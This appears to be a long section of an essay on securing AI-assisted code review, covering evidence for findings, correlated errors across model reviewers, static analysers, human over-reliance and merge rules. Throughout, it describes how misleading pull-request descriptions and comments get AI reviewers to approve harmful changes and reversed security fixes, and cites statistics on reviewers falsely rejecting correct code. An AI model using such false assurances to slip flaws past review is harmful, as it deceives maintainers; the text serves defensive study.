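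Newer models are much better at explaining bugs in short programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined older models, including GPT-4o, on small programming exercises. When these models correctly rejected a program, they described the symptoms correctly in more than 90% of cases but the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the study in November 2026 with six recent models, among them GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It found that 99.5% of the explanations located the planted defect and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. The two studies scored explanations differently, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large improvement.

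That success has not carried over to harder code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of real C/C++ functions with use-after-free errors. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 named the correct type of vulnerability in only 13% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, and the smaller Gemma 4 in 3%. Between 19% and 34% of the models' answers relied on claims about unseen functions or project conventions that could not be confirmed from the supplied code. The abstract reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the paper's breakdown by model suggests a rate that high only for Sonnet 5.

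### Evidence for a finding

A project can require a reviewer to support each finding with evidence that somebody else can check. The main kinds differ in what they establish:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File and line | Where to look | The line may be harmless |
| Data path from an input to a sensitive operation | How an attacker's value could reach the operation | A check along the path may stop it |
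| Failing test | The code behaves in a particular way on a particular input | The test may expect the wrong behaviour |
| Reproduced fault | The fault occurs when the program runs | The conditions may be unrealistic |

A data path is more useful than a location because a reader can check each step. In EVIDENT, a warning lists the untrusted source, the points its value passes through, the operation it reaches and the condition that would make that operation fail. A reviewer that only names a dangerous-looking function gives the reader only the operation.

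The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation goes further, requiring anyone who reports a vulnerability to include a way to trigger it. An issue that cannot be reproduced does not count as a security bug. The suspected location and a tested fix are desirable but optional. In May 2026, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, proposed further requirements for reports written with AI, because unverified ones were wasting maintainers' time. Some automated tools follow a similar standard. OpenAI's Codex Security tries to reproduce likely vulnerabilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing code written by AI agents, downgrades a finding to an informational note if no test demonstrates it.

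These rules suit people sorting through many reports, but they are risky as conditions for blocking a merge. A fault may need special hardware, unusual timing or a configuration that the reviewer cannot recreate. If the pipeline drops every finding it fails to reproduce, a submitter benefits from any flaw that is hard to trigger. Reproducing a finding should therefore raise its priority, but a failed attempt should leave it open.

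A test also needs checking. *TestJack* calls for the same test to pass on a trusted reference version where one exists. For a pull request that removes a protection, the code on the target branch can serve as that reference, so the test should pass before the change and fail after it. Unless the test is known to pass before the change, its failure afterwards might only show that the reviewer misunderstood what the program is supposed to do.

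Passing tests are much weaker evidence of safety. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, inputs that the tests had not covered exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct. One search for such inputs confirmed 39 of these defects. In 29 of those 39 cases, a reviewer had already named the problem, but its rejection had been scored as a false alarm. Showing reviewers the results of a few example runs lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points. Tests help most when they target the specific claim in dispute.

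### Checking parsed code instead of raw text

A verifier can wrongly confirm a safety claim if it treats the submitter's text as evidence. For example, it might search the file for the name of a cleaning function to check that a program cleans its input, but a comment containing that name would also match. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that text that never executes could satisfy such searches in CodeRabbit.

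Searching parsed code, as the redaction pipeline does to find comments, avoids this mistake. Liu and Gao's analyser also works on parsed code. It counts a condition as protection only if the condition holds on every path to the operation, so a check that merely appears above the operation is not enough.

Hu and colleagues give an example in which a comment misled both the reviewing model and a second model that judged its explanation. A function removed an entry from an index but did not release the entry's memory. A comment beside the call could be read as saying that the function did release it. The reviewing model concluded that the next access used released memory. Its verdict was correct because the program did contain a use-after-free error, but the error was several lines further down. The second model relied on the same comment and approved the explanation.

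The VERA system makes the AI reviewer fill in a structured record instead of free prose. For memory errors, the record lists each pointer, the operations on it and its state (null, allocated or freed) along each path. A use-after-free error appears in the record as an access to memory in the freed state. A program compares the record with the parsed code and checks that each change of state follows from an operation in the code. In the example, it finds no release of memory where the reviewer recorded one.

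Hu and colleagues report that a model judging free-form explanations missed 87% of the cases in which VERA found an error. That figure treats VERA's findings as correct, and the two methods judged different outputs. VERA also found errors about equally often behind correct and incorrect verdicts. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right by luck, but many of the errors may instead be incomplete records that did not affect the verdict.

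A better test used records with known errors inserted. VERA's program caught every impossible change of state, with few false alarms, but only 53% to 68% of the errors in the list of variables and operations. Detecting an unsupported assumption, such as one taken from a comment, still required a language model. With GPT-4.1, VERA caught only 20% to 47% of these assumptions. With Mistral Large, it caught at least 90% but raised false alarms in up to 12% of the other cases.

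Parsing also doesn't show whether code will run. A check inside a branch that never executes still appears as a condition in the parsed program. VERA recognises only obvious cases, such as a branch whose condition is always false by definition. In the tests with inserted errors, it caught between 44% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type of vulnerability. To confirm an assurance that depends on a check inside a branch, the verifier has to follow the program's control flow or run the code.

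## Requiring a second model, a static analyser or a person to agree

Another view is that no single automated verdict should decide a merge, however well the project protects that verdict. A pull request has to satisfy at least two reviewers, and any one of them can block it. This is the add-only rule applied to separate reviewers instead of two calls to the same one. The second reviewer helps less when both often miss the same flaws.

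### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of the vulnerable changes. The correlation r between their misses is 0 if a miss by one is no guide to a miss by the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same changes. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

Independent reviewers would both miss p², and the other term is the extra overlap. (By definition, r is the share both miss minus p², divided by p(1 − p), and the formula only rearranges this.) With p = 10%:

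| Correlation r | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A project that assumed independence when r was 0.5 would underestimate the number of vulnerabilities it missed by a factor of more than five. Even with r at 0.5, the second reviewer would catch nearly half of what the first missed.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for how often two reviewers with different miss rates both miss the same defect: p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)), where r is the correlation between their misses. The result cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates. If one reviewer misses 10% of defects and the other misses 5%, both miss 0.5% when their misses are independent, and at most 5% when they are correlated.

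Requiring agreement also increases false alarms, because a safe change has to get past both reviewers. If each wrongly flags 10% of safe changes, they hold back 19% when their false alarms are independent and 14.5% when r is 0.5. Measured rates are often much higher than 10%. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of vulnerable samples and 36% of safe ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 90% and 28%. A rule requiring both to approve would miss at most 9% of the vulnerable samples, but it would hold back between 36% and 64% of the safe ones, which somebody would then have to check.

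### A different model, a different input or a different method

Two reviewers can differ in the model they use, in what they read, or in how they reach a verdict. What they read matters most for in-band bias, because a model from another company still sees the same false assurance if it receives the same description.

Reading the same text can make two models' misses correlated, even when their errors would otherwise be independent. Suppose each model misses 10% of flaws when the description is neutral and 50% when it contains a false assurance, and half of the vulnerable pull requests contain one. Each model then misses 30% of flaws overall, so if their misses were independent, 9% of flaws would get past both. Instead, 1% get past both in the neutral half and 25% in the other half, which averages 13% and gives a correlation (r) of about 0.19.

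The next table uses the same invented rates and covers only pull requests with a false assurance. The first reviewer reads the text and misses 50%. The 60% for the static analyser is also assumed, but the figures further down show that it is realistic.

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model that reads the text | 50% | 25% | 50% |
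| A model that sees only the code | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Static analyser | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The model that sees only the code performs far better than either alternative, and its worst case is better than the best case of either. It could even be the same model as the first reviewer. Buying a second model without changing the input seems to me the wrong way to spend the money, at least when the submitter may be writing to mislead.

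If the second reviewer also reads the first reviewer's verdict, a mistake can pass from one to the other, along with whatever caused it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an earlier pilot in which later stages could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Giving agents opposing roles does not solve the problem if they all read the submitter's text, as the failure of the debate system VulTrial showed.

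### Correlated errors between language models

Most measurements of how far models share their errors come from tasks other than code review. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

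The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It cannot be used as r in the formula above, because a reviewer that can only pass or flag a vulnerable change has just one wrong answer, which is to pass it. The tendency of more accurate models to share more of their errors does apply to code review. If that trend has continued, the leading models of December 2026 may share more of their remaining errors than the models Kim and colleagues studied.

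In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r, the average correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and r was 0.391. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes from k judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)·r), which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At this correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 2.6 effective votes.

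If every reviewer must approve a change, a bad change passes only when all of them fail. All nine judge models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Choosing models from different families hardly helped, as the correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

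Some of these items were hard for people too, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this disagreement explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting. The correlation is therefore not just a result of ambiguous questions, but the items were sentence pairs, so the finding may not apply to pull requests.

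A drop in correlation can leave the number of shared errors almost unchanged. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge factual claims and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because the overlap in the formula also depends on each model's error rate, and a partner chosen because it is different may also make more errors.

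Programs written by different models can also fail on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, that share was below 30%. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers given the same specification also produced programs that failed on the same inputs, even though they had worked separately.

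### Two models reviewing the same work

Song's experiment is closer to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 documents (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Opus 4.6, in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 then reviewed them with the same instructions and no description of their purpose. Together, one review by each model found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Opus.

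Opus missed 94 errors in its first review and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They had 65 misses in common, compared with the 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation is about 0.31, which is a little lower than Kohli's average but much too high to treat the two reviews as independent.

The advantage of the mixed pair may also have little to do with combining different models. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. Song says the experiment does not separate the effect of using a different reviewer from that of using a better one. The planted errors included factual mistakes and missing features, a program matched the findings to them, and all the documents were in Korean, so I would not rely on the exact figures for vulnerabilities.

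On the ten programs, Opus was better than GPT-5.4 at reviewing code that Opus had written. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right, was 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4. The sample is small, but the result is some evidence against the view that a model must never review its own code.

Which model writes the code and which reviews it can also matter. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming tasks, then review and correct each other's drafts without running them.

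| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 faulty drafts when it reviewed them itself, and Opus repaired 26, so most of the improvement came from having a review at all. Opus was also the stronger programmer on these tasks, so its extra repairs may reflect skill rather than a different point of view. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus, it broke 13 correct programs and repaired three faulty ones. A second reviewer that can only object is safer than one that can edit, because under a merge rule GPT-5.5 could not have rewritten anything and its 13 mistakes would probably have been false alarms.

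*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) found no reliable gain from combining several AI code reviewers. It tested averaging, voting and trained models that weighed the reviewers against each other. The combination chosen on separate data reached 73.5% accuracy on pairs of changes, the same as the best single reviewer. The best result of any method was 74.5%, and the one-point difference could be due to chance.

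*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* also reports a set of vulnerable samples that every model missed and some safe samples that every model flagged, so no vote among those models could correct these errors. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), only 11 of the verified review comments came from three models, and many came from just one. This small overlap does not show that the models miss different problems, because models that each find a small share of the possible comments will rarely find the same ones, even if they miss much the same things.

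None of these experiments measured the correlation between two AI reviewers reading the same misleading description. A project would need this measurement before counting a second model as protection against in-band bias. There is good reason to expect a higher correlation than on neutral input, because the same description could mislead both reviewers.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when AI also writes the code, a similar model reviewing it will tend to have the same blind spots. The paper cites research in which the errors of AI-written test programs clustered together, while human errors were spread widely. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can now review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Song's result on code suggests that such a review can still be useful, but it should not count as an independent opinion.

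### A static analyser as the second reviewer

Unlike a language model, a static analyser applies its rules to the parsed code, so a paragraph explaining why a check was unnecessary does not affect the result. However, many analysers let developers silence a warning with a special comment or a settings file, so the project should ignore any such comments or settings that the pull request adds.

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) cites systematic comparisons in which models and analysers made different errors and neither was clearly better. A second reviewer is useful when its errors differ from the first's. Thornton's high score for a model assisted by an analyser is consistent with this, although the test set favoured the analyser.

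Static analysers miss many vulnerabilities. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites a study in which six analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 real C programs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free version of the analyser Semgrep found none of four known vulnerabilities in website plugins, while a language model found three. Semgrep might have found more with better rules, but it is difficult to write general rules for flaws in a program's own logic, such as showing one customer another customer's invoice.

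Analysers raise false alarms as well. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, with human-checked verdicts on 1,080 AI-written code samples. Semgrep classed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the true share of 61%, but only 65% of its reports matched the human verdict on the same sample. For CodeQL, 61% matched.

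Adding a poor reviewer with independent errors can help about as much as adding a good one with correlated errors. If an AI reviewer misses 10% of flaws, adding an independent analyser that misses 60% reduces the share missed by both to 6%. Adding a second model that also misses 10%, and whose misses correlate with the first's at r = 0.5, reduces it to 5.5%. If a false assurance then raises both models' miss rates to 50% and the correlation stays the same, the two models together miss 37.5% of flaws. The first model and the analyser together miss 30%, because the assurance does not change the analyser's miss rate.

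This advantage disappears if the project gives the analyser's warnings to the AI reviewer and lets the reviewer dismiss them. Liu and Gao cite work in which coding agents filtered out most of an analyser's false alarms but risked suppressing real vulnerabilities too. A reviewer that has read the submitter's description can dismiss a correct warning for the reason given there. The analyser's result should therefore go straight to the merge rule. GitHub supports this by letting a project require chosen automated checks to succeed before a merge. If there are too many false alarms, a model that sees only the code, or a person, can sort them.

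### What influences human reviewers

A person can ask the submitter questions, run the program and notice that a request makes no sense for the project. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to about four to six effective votes, roughly twice as many as panels of models. The estimate for people is somewhat too high, because the majority opinion of the same group served as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have been counted.

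Human reviewers also react to things other than the code. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the pushback Google's engineers met in code review varied with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. They estimated that these differences took up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day. Pushback here means conflict that an engineer perceives as unnecessary while a reviewer is blocking a change, so the study concerns how reviewers treated engineers, not how many flaws the reviewers missed.

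Google has also tested redaction with human reviewers. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (2021), Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues used a browser extension to hide the author's identity in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers. Reviewers could often guess the author. According to a press report, *Google looks to reduce pushback bias in developers software code review*, guessing was harder in some types of review, and review times and quality appeared about the same with and without names.

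The experiment suggests that hiding names is practical, at least inside one large company. It is much weaker evidence about security, since it was not designed to test whether a respected name makes reviewers overlook vulnerabilities. Reviewers could guess who wrote the code because they knew what their colleagues worked on. Reviewers of a stranger's pull request to an open-source project have less to guess from, and the account name may influence their first impression more.

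Comments can also change how people review code. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants reviewed four Python files written by people, with comments falsely stating that an AI tool had generated some of the code. Participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more closely.

I know of no experiment that compares how often human reviewers approve the same vulnerable change with an honest description and with a misleading one. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention two real cases in which reviewers let harmful changes through. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel as ordinary contributions, and some got past review. In the XZ Utils case, a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in what looked like routine maintenance of a widely used compression tool. Neither case had a control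 group, so we can't tell whether the explanations persuaded the reviewers or the flaws were hard to see.

Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test human reviewers either. Their 32 successes in 33 attempts were against AI reviewers alone. They point out that a biased AI reviewer is only one weakened check among several when a project also uses human review, automated tests and static analysis. It is unknown how many of the 32 a maintainer would have stopped.

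### When people read the AI review first

Many projects already have an AI review the code first and a person make the decision. The AI's review gives the person a starting point, but it also makes their judgement depend on the AI's.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment with 29 developers. Some reviewed code unaided, and others started from a review written by ChatGPT. The second group kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and looked mostly at the code it had flagged. They found no more high-severity issues than the unaided developers.

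Where the developers looked is more worrying than their keeping 89% of the issues, many of which may have been valid. If a false assurance has led the AI reviewer to pass over the dangerous lines, it will comment on other lines, and the person will look there instead. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2024, but people may be less inclined to search for what a better reviewer missed. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), people who labelled text with a model's help questioned its suggestions at first and grew more comfortable with them over time.

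Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias, and Liu and Gao summarise decades of research on it. People make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not report it. Wrongly approving a pull request that the AI reviewer has passed is an error of omission. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the explanation is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is an argument for including a line number or a failing test with each finding.

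Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. In code review, the maintainer would read the diff, write down any concerns, and only then open the AI review. This is the same order as in code-first review and needs the same protection, so the AI's approval should not be able to erase a concern the maintainer has recorded. This process takes longer than skimming a summary, so a project that does not have time to do it for every pull request has to choose which ones to use it on.

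### Merge rules and the changes that still need a person

On GitHub, a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced the option to count Copilot's approval towards that number. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment alone never counts as an approval.

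Administrators can control the option for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and limit it to certain file paths. If the submitter pushes new commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would, and somebody can request a new review. This prevents a submitter from getting approval for harmless code and then replacing it.

If a project requires one approval and counts Copilot's, Copilot alone can satisfy the rule, so the rule does not guarantee that a second person has seen the code. The simplest remedy is to require two approvals wherever Copilot may approve. A project that also uses Copilot to write code should not count Copilot's approval of those changes.

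Maintainers have sometimes been given an AI reviewer without asking for one. When GitHub's Code Quality product became generally available in July 2026, turning it on also made Copilot review every pull request to the main branch. GitHub reversed this in August after users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice (GitHub, 2026). Other vendors are also adding AI review to pull requests. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, can now look for vulnerabilities within GitHub's pull request workflow (Smith, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*).

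Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against over-relying on AI review and stress human oversight and trust in the contributor. I take this to mean that an AI approval should never be enough for contributors whom the project has no reason to trust. Trust doesn't make an AI approval sufficient either, since the XZ backdoor came from somebody who had earned the project's trust, and an attacker may take over a trusted account. A good record can justify less scrutiny for a change to the documentation, but hardly for a change to the login code.

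*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a named person decide, from how critical or complex a change is, whether the AI review is enough. This makes somebody accountable, but that person could be misled as well, for instance by a description that presents a dangerous change as routine tidying. It is safer to base most of the decision on facts that the submitter's text cannot alter, such as which files the change touches and what it deletes. On the evidence so far, a person should approve at least these changes:

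- Changes to login, permissions, cryptography or the handling of outside input, and any change that removes a check or reverses an earlier security fix. Melo and colleagues and Alexopoulos and colleagues both got AI reviewers to approve reversed fixes.
- Changes to the review instructions, the automated checks, the build scripts or the project's dependencies, because these affect how the project reviews later changes or bring in code that the diff does not show.
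- Changes that any reviewer or analyser has flagged, and changes for which a reviewer returned an error, a refusal or no clear verdict.
- Changes whose safety depends on something outside the repository, such as another team's approval or the behaviour of another service.
- Changes to executable code from contributors without a record in the project.

Copilot's path limits can enforce part of this list, since a project can let Copilot approve only changes to documentation or translations. A path is a crude guide to risk, because a harmless-looking test file may run with access to the project's passwords. But the submitter's description cannot change whether a path rule applies. Where the rule requires a person's approval, that person should see the diff before the description and the AI's verdict, or both approvals may be based on the same sentence in the description.

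## Whether the reviewer needs the text that removal takes away

Redaction and code-first review both rely on the reviewer being able to find vulnerabilities without the submitter's text. Whether the reviewer can do this depends on the kind of problem it is looking for.

### The case for keeping the text

Whether a program is correct depends on what it is supposed to do. If a function rounds a price down to a whole number, the code alone doesn't show whether this is a bug. The description and the linked issue (the report or request that the pull request responds to) are often the only written record of the intended behaviour.

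Some security rules also exist only as policy. For example, whether code that lets every manager see every salary is a leak depends on the company's policy. In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code cited the project's security guide when it objected to one harmful change to the database tool WhoDB. That guide was a file in the repository, so redaction would not have removed it. The need to know the policy is a good reason to give the reviewer trusted documents, but a much weaker reason to give it the submitter's description.

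The third argument is that a mismatch between the stated purpose and the actual change is itself a warning sign. Alexopoulos and colleagues report three such cases from tests in which the misleading text followed fixed templates. Claude Code found that a change to Cherry Studio "directly contradicts its stated purpose", and that a change to MLflow made the code less secure rather than more. It also rejected a change to a software kit for connecting AI models to tools, because the code removed a protection promised in the description.

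Only the last of these rejections depended on the mismatch. Claude Code had already rejected the other two changes when the text was neutral, but it approved the third both then and after full redaction. Keeping the text therefore gained one rejection among 17 harmful changes, and only under one type of template. Melo and colleagues' benchmark provides better evidence that mismatches help the reviewer, because GPT-5.5 rejected many changes there over mismatched descriptions.

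### General review with and without descriptions

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* tested whether models need to know what code is meant to do in order to review it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2024, judged 492 AI-written solutions to short programming problems, of which 234 passed all their tests. With the problem description, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 63.9%. Both did worse without it, and Gemini fell to 55.6%, where calling every solution incorrect would have scored 52.4%. Without the description, Gemini's proposed changes also broke more working code, turning 23.8% of the correct solutions into incorrect ones, compared with 13.5% when it had the description.

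These descriptions were accurate specifications written by someone other than the code's author, so they resemble a maintainer's issue more than a submitter's account of their own work.

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ContextCRBench, a benchmark of 67,910 entries from real pull requests in 90 projects. They tested four closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and four open ones (Codestral and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder) on a sample of 1,080 entries. The models date from 2023 to January 2025.

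In one task, the model judged whether a hunk (a continuous block of changed lines) was ready to merge. Half the hunks came from merged code. In another task, it had to find the line that a human reviewer had commented on. The table gives average accuracy for the first task and the share of correct first guesses for the second, both in per cent.

| Supplied with the hunk | Merge decision, closed models | Merge decision, open models | Line found, closed models | Line found, open models |
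|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2 | 43.2 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| Issue | 45.3 | 45.5 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Description | 49.7 | 50.8 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| Issue and description | 50.5 | 50.1 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
| Surrounding code, before and after | 42.2 | 45.6 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

Adding the submitter's text raised the closed models' accuracy on merge decisions by 22 percentage points, far more than adding surrounding code did. But this only brought the models up to chance, which is 50% on a balanced set.

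GPT-4o's precision and F1 scores show that, without text, it gave one of the two answers for 33% of the hunks where that answer was right and 84% of those where it was wrong. With the issue and description, the figures were 89% and 87%. GPT-4o was no longer making a systematic error, but was instead giving nearly 90% of hunks the same verdict. A project may leave sound code unmerged for many reasons, and the strange error GPT-4o made without text suggests that the models were judging something other than what the merge label records.

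Finding the right line is closer to finding a flaw, and the submitter's description made almost no difference to it. The linked issue helped the closed models by 2.5 points. If that small gain is real, it is a reason to keep text written by someone other than the submitter. The submitter still chooses which issue to link, so a pipeline should accept only issues that a maintainer has written or confirmed.

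Hu, Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the text corrected a mistake. A change to the search engine Elasticsearch removed one comparison from an equality check. Without the issue and description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected that the check might now give wrong results. With them, it called the comparison unnecessary and approved the change, which the project had merged. The quoted parts of the issue and description don't mention the comparison, so the model seems to have based its justification on their general subject. The text was honest and the approval was right in this case, but relying on an untested explanation for a removed check also led reviewers to approve reversed security fixes.

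More context can also make reviews worse, even when everything added is accurate. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests and compared their findings with the comments of human reviewers. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems, and all eight did worse as Kumar added more material about the code. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), all seven models scored lower with five retrieved code files than with one. Neither benchmark measures the value of descriptions, because Kumar varied the code context and *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* supplied the issue text every time.

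### Why a vulnerability may need less explanation

None of these experiments reports how descriptions affect vulnerability detection. Kumar's set contains only one security fix, and the other comparisons concern correctness or readiness to merge. The security evidence is less direct. True notes raised accuracy by only two points in Liu and Gao's study, and stripping comments from honest code did no clear harm in Sun and colleagues' tests.

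The main argument for removing the submitter's text is that a flaw, such as a write past the end of an array, is in the code however the submitter describes the change. To find this kind of flaw, the reviewer needs the code, its callers and general knowledge of what is dangerous. To find flaws in permissions or business rules, it also needs to know who may do what, and the maintainers are a better source for that than the person asking for approval.

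Even an honest description can contain a false assurance about the line that is wrong. People who introduce a vulnerability by accident usually believe that their code is safe, and they describe what they meant to write.

This also helps explain why stripping comments seemed to help some models and harm others in the tests by Thornton and by Sun and colleagues. A comment can do several things at once:

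- It can supply a fact that the model would not have worked out from the code.
- It can reassure the model, so that it stops checking.
- It can draw attention to a line, which may help even when the comment is false.
- It can make the model more or less willing to flag anything at all.

Stripping removes all of these effects, so its net effect depends on the model and on the comments in the test set. A model that reads code poorly has more to gain from a true comment and is probably also easier to mislead with a false one. Most of the measured differences are so small that their direction could be due to chance, which makes them a poor basis for a rule about which models need comments.

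### Detecting a mismatch between purpose and code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. Their detector scores each pull request without using a language model. The score depends on whether the length of the description suits the size of the change (30%), whether the pull request modifies the types of file it mentions (40%), and whether the wording fits the type of task (30%).

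The detector flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Projects accepted 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. The omissions matter more for security, because a change that was never made cannot introduce a flaw.

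Much of the difference in acceptance may come from unfinished work. GitHub Copilot's agent wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and work-in-progress markers, which suggests many of the mismatches were obvious and harmless.

On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, 74% of the detector's warnings were correct, but it found only 55% of the clear mismatches. It would also miss a dangerous edit to a login file if the description mentioned the file and was a suitable length.

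A language model can compare the meaning of text and code. One prompt in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for commit messages, has the model check whether the message describes the real changes, whether its scope fits, and whether it omits anything important. But *DocPrism* (2025), which compares code with its documentation, points out that a mismatch probably indicates an error without showing whether the code or the documentation is wrong. A mismatch should therefore go to the submitter or a maintainer as a question, and the model should not assume that the text is right.

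*Testora* (2025) adds evidence from running the code. It uses the title, description, commit messages, discussion and diff to look for changes in behaviour that do not fit the stated intention, and supplies a test that exposes any it finds. Its definition of an intended change has a limit that applies to every mismatch check. If the submitter openly declares that the pull request removes a check but gives a false reason, the behaviour still fits the stated intention, so *Testora* classes it as intended.

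Comparing purpose with code also causes false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26% and 62% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark and prompt, but accepted at most 7% of faulty ones. Across the five models tested, 14% of the explanations for wrong rejections relied on a requirement that didn't exist, and 12% relied on a misreading of a real one. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised GPT-4o's false rejections on one benchmark from 26% to 73%.

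Recent models are much better at this on short programs. The November 2026 results in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, described above, imply that those models rejected at most about 6% of correct programs. Pull request descriptions are vaguer than programming exercises, so the rate could be higher in a real project.

### A split review of one change

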